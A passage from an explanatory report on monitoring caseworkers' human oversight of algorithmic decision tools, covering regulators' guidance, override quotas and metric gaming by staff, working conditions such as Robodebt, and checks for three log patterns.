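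AP also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the group an algorithm has selected for investigation, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the queue is suspicious. This could also help with omission errors, because some of the people added may have problems the algorithm missed.

The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS) published a briefing on human oversight in September 2025. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends external audits of how far operators depend on a system, but does not offer a legal interpretation. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An audit found that police followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this figure may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it raises doubts about whether officers were judging independently.

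Article 14, the ICO toolkit and AP's consultation draft don't ask for override rates by confidence or a measure of explanation use. EDPS comes closer to asking for override rates by confidence. It says systems should give operators confidence scores, and organisations that review only a sample of decisions should review more of the low-confidence ones. This advice helps decide which cases a person should see, but it doesn't involve comparing how the person responds to different scores. An office that follows it should still sample some high-confidence cases for comparison.

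Organisations therefore choose whether to use the two signals, and the results wouldn't prove either compliance or a breach.

### When staff know what the office measures

AP warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less inclined to question an algorithm openly. In Poland, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". AP thinks organisations can help prevent this effect through how they conduct and explain their monitoring.

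Managers can create the opposite pressure by investigating people who override too little. Suppose the benefits office tells staff to override at least 15% of recommendations scored at 60%. Lena has 200 such cases. The scores are calibrated, so 80 of the recommendations are wrong. She normally overrides 16 of the 200, correcting 14 errors and overturning two correct recommendations.

To reach 30 overrides, Lena picks another 14 recommendations at random from those she had accepted. On average, five of these extra overrides correct errors and nine create them. Her results change as follows, assuming that she overrides 2% of recommendations scored at 95% throughout:

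| | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate at 60% | 8% | 15% |
| Gap between override rates at 60% and 95% | 6 points | 13 points |
| Error discrimination at 60% | About 16 points | About 15 points |
| Wrong final decisions at 60% (of 200) | 68 | 72 |

On the dashboard, Lena seems to have become much more responsive to the confidence score, but four more applicants receive the wrong decision.

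Engagement with explanations is even easier to inflate. If the office sets a target of opening the explanation panel in 90% of cases, a caseworker can meet it by opening and closing the panel without reading it. A minimum viewing time wouldn't prevent this, because caseworkers can wait before closing it.

Staff can also disagree in ways the office doesn't count. A caseworker worried about having too many overrides might escalate doubtful claims instead or, like some of the Polish counsellors, adjust the information entered. Either would lower the recorded override rate even if the caseworker disagreed just as often.

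The office can look for these effects by introducing the dashboard to a random half of its teams first and comparing the two halves on something the dashboard doesn't reward, such as how well they tell planted errors from correct recommendations. If panel openings rise from 40% to 90% in the monitored teams but those teams are no better than the others at telling the two apart, the extra openings have probably achieved little. Logs from before the announcement are also worth keeping, because staff had no reason to perform for a measure they didn't know about.

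Secret monitoring would avoid some of this gaming, but it would probably damage trust once staff found out. A log that names caseworkers is also personal data about them, so privacy law covers the monitoring as well as the benefit claims. A better approach is to tell staff what the office records, examine samples of both acceptances and overrides, and keep the two signals out of performance targets. AP's draft says reviewers should not be punished for a mistake, but also that they may face consequences for incorrect decisions and that the organisation should be able to assess the quality of their work. An office could reconcile these by giving feedback on a single missed error and reserving formal action for failures that continue after training.

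### Individual causes and working conditions

The argument for monitoring individuals starts with the applicants, because someone who wrongly loses housing support is no better off if the caseworker was tired or poorly trained. Operators also differ, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did, so a satisfactory team average can hide a person who catches very few errors. The ICO toolkit recommends a process for reviewing or overturning decisions again in case there is "one rogue human reviewer", and an organisation can't use that process unless it can identify the reviewer.

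The argument for examining working conditions first is that they can make careful review impossible. Suppose the benefits office requires 80 decisions in a seven-hour day, which allows just over five minutes for each. If checking the documents properly takes eight minutes, even a tireless caseworker can check only 52 claims. The other 28, or 35%, will go through unchecked, and retraining or replacing the caseworker won't change that. AP does not suggest an ideal review time, because it depends on the decision, but in its draft it asks organisations whether they set a minimum number of decisions a day.

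Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example of organisational pressure. It compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. According to EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. A log of their decisions might well have looked like widespread automation bias, although the remedy would have been to change the targets.

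An employer's interests can affect decisions even without a target. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If low-confidence loans are more profitable, for example, staff might approve them for the profit rather than because they agree with the system.

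Override rates also depend on the interface and the operator's authority. An operator who spots every error can still have an override rate of zero if they don't know how to enter a correction or aren't free to make one. AP gives the example of a manager who sees that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it in the system. EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited overrides.

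EDPS argues that after a failure, organisations should start by asking why the system and procedures allowed it, rather than why the operator didn't stop it. This order is usually better for log patterns too, because the office can check a quota or an override button in a day, whereas testing one person with planted errors can take months. Poor conditions would also make an individual operator's figures hard to interpret.

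Comparing colleagues can help an office decide where to look. Suppose 20 caseworkers receive claims at random from the same queue. If 18 of them accept most claims within five seconds, the office should look at the workload and the screen. If only one does, it should talk to that person, though the cause may still be organisational. For example, their account may not be able to open the filing system, or their supervisor may have told them not to override.

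There are two exceptions to starting with working conditions. If a pattern suggests that applicants are being harmed now, the office should have someone re-examine a sample of the affected decisions without waiting to learn the cause. And if one caseworker's results are far worse than those of colleagues with the same queue, time and tools, the office has little reason to delay an individual review.

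### Next checks for three log patterns

Each pattern below has at least two plausible causes, and the next check should distinguish between them. Before any of these checks, the office should confirm that caseworkers have enough time, can access the documents and are free to override.

| Log pattern | One possible cause | A rival cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal override rates at high and low confidence | The caseworker's overrides depend on neither the score nor the evidence | The score doesn't predict errors on these claims | Test calibration on claims with known answers. If the score does predict errors, measure error discrimination within each confidence band |
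| Override rate falls steeply as confidence rises, but the log shows no verification | The caseworker reacts to the score alone, perhaps to meet a quota | The caseworker checks evidence outside the log, on paper or by phone | Plant errors among right recommendations with the same score. Someone using only the score can't tell them apart |
| Fast acceptance without opening explanations | The caseworker agrees by reflex | The claims are easy, or the caseworker has already reached the same answer from the documents | Record initial judgments on a random sample of claims, and compare error discrimination in fast and slow reviews of similar difficulty |
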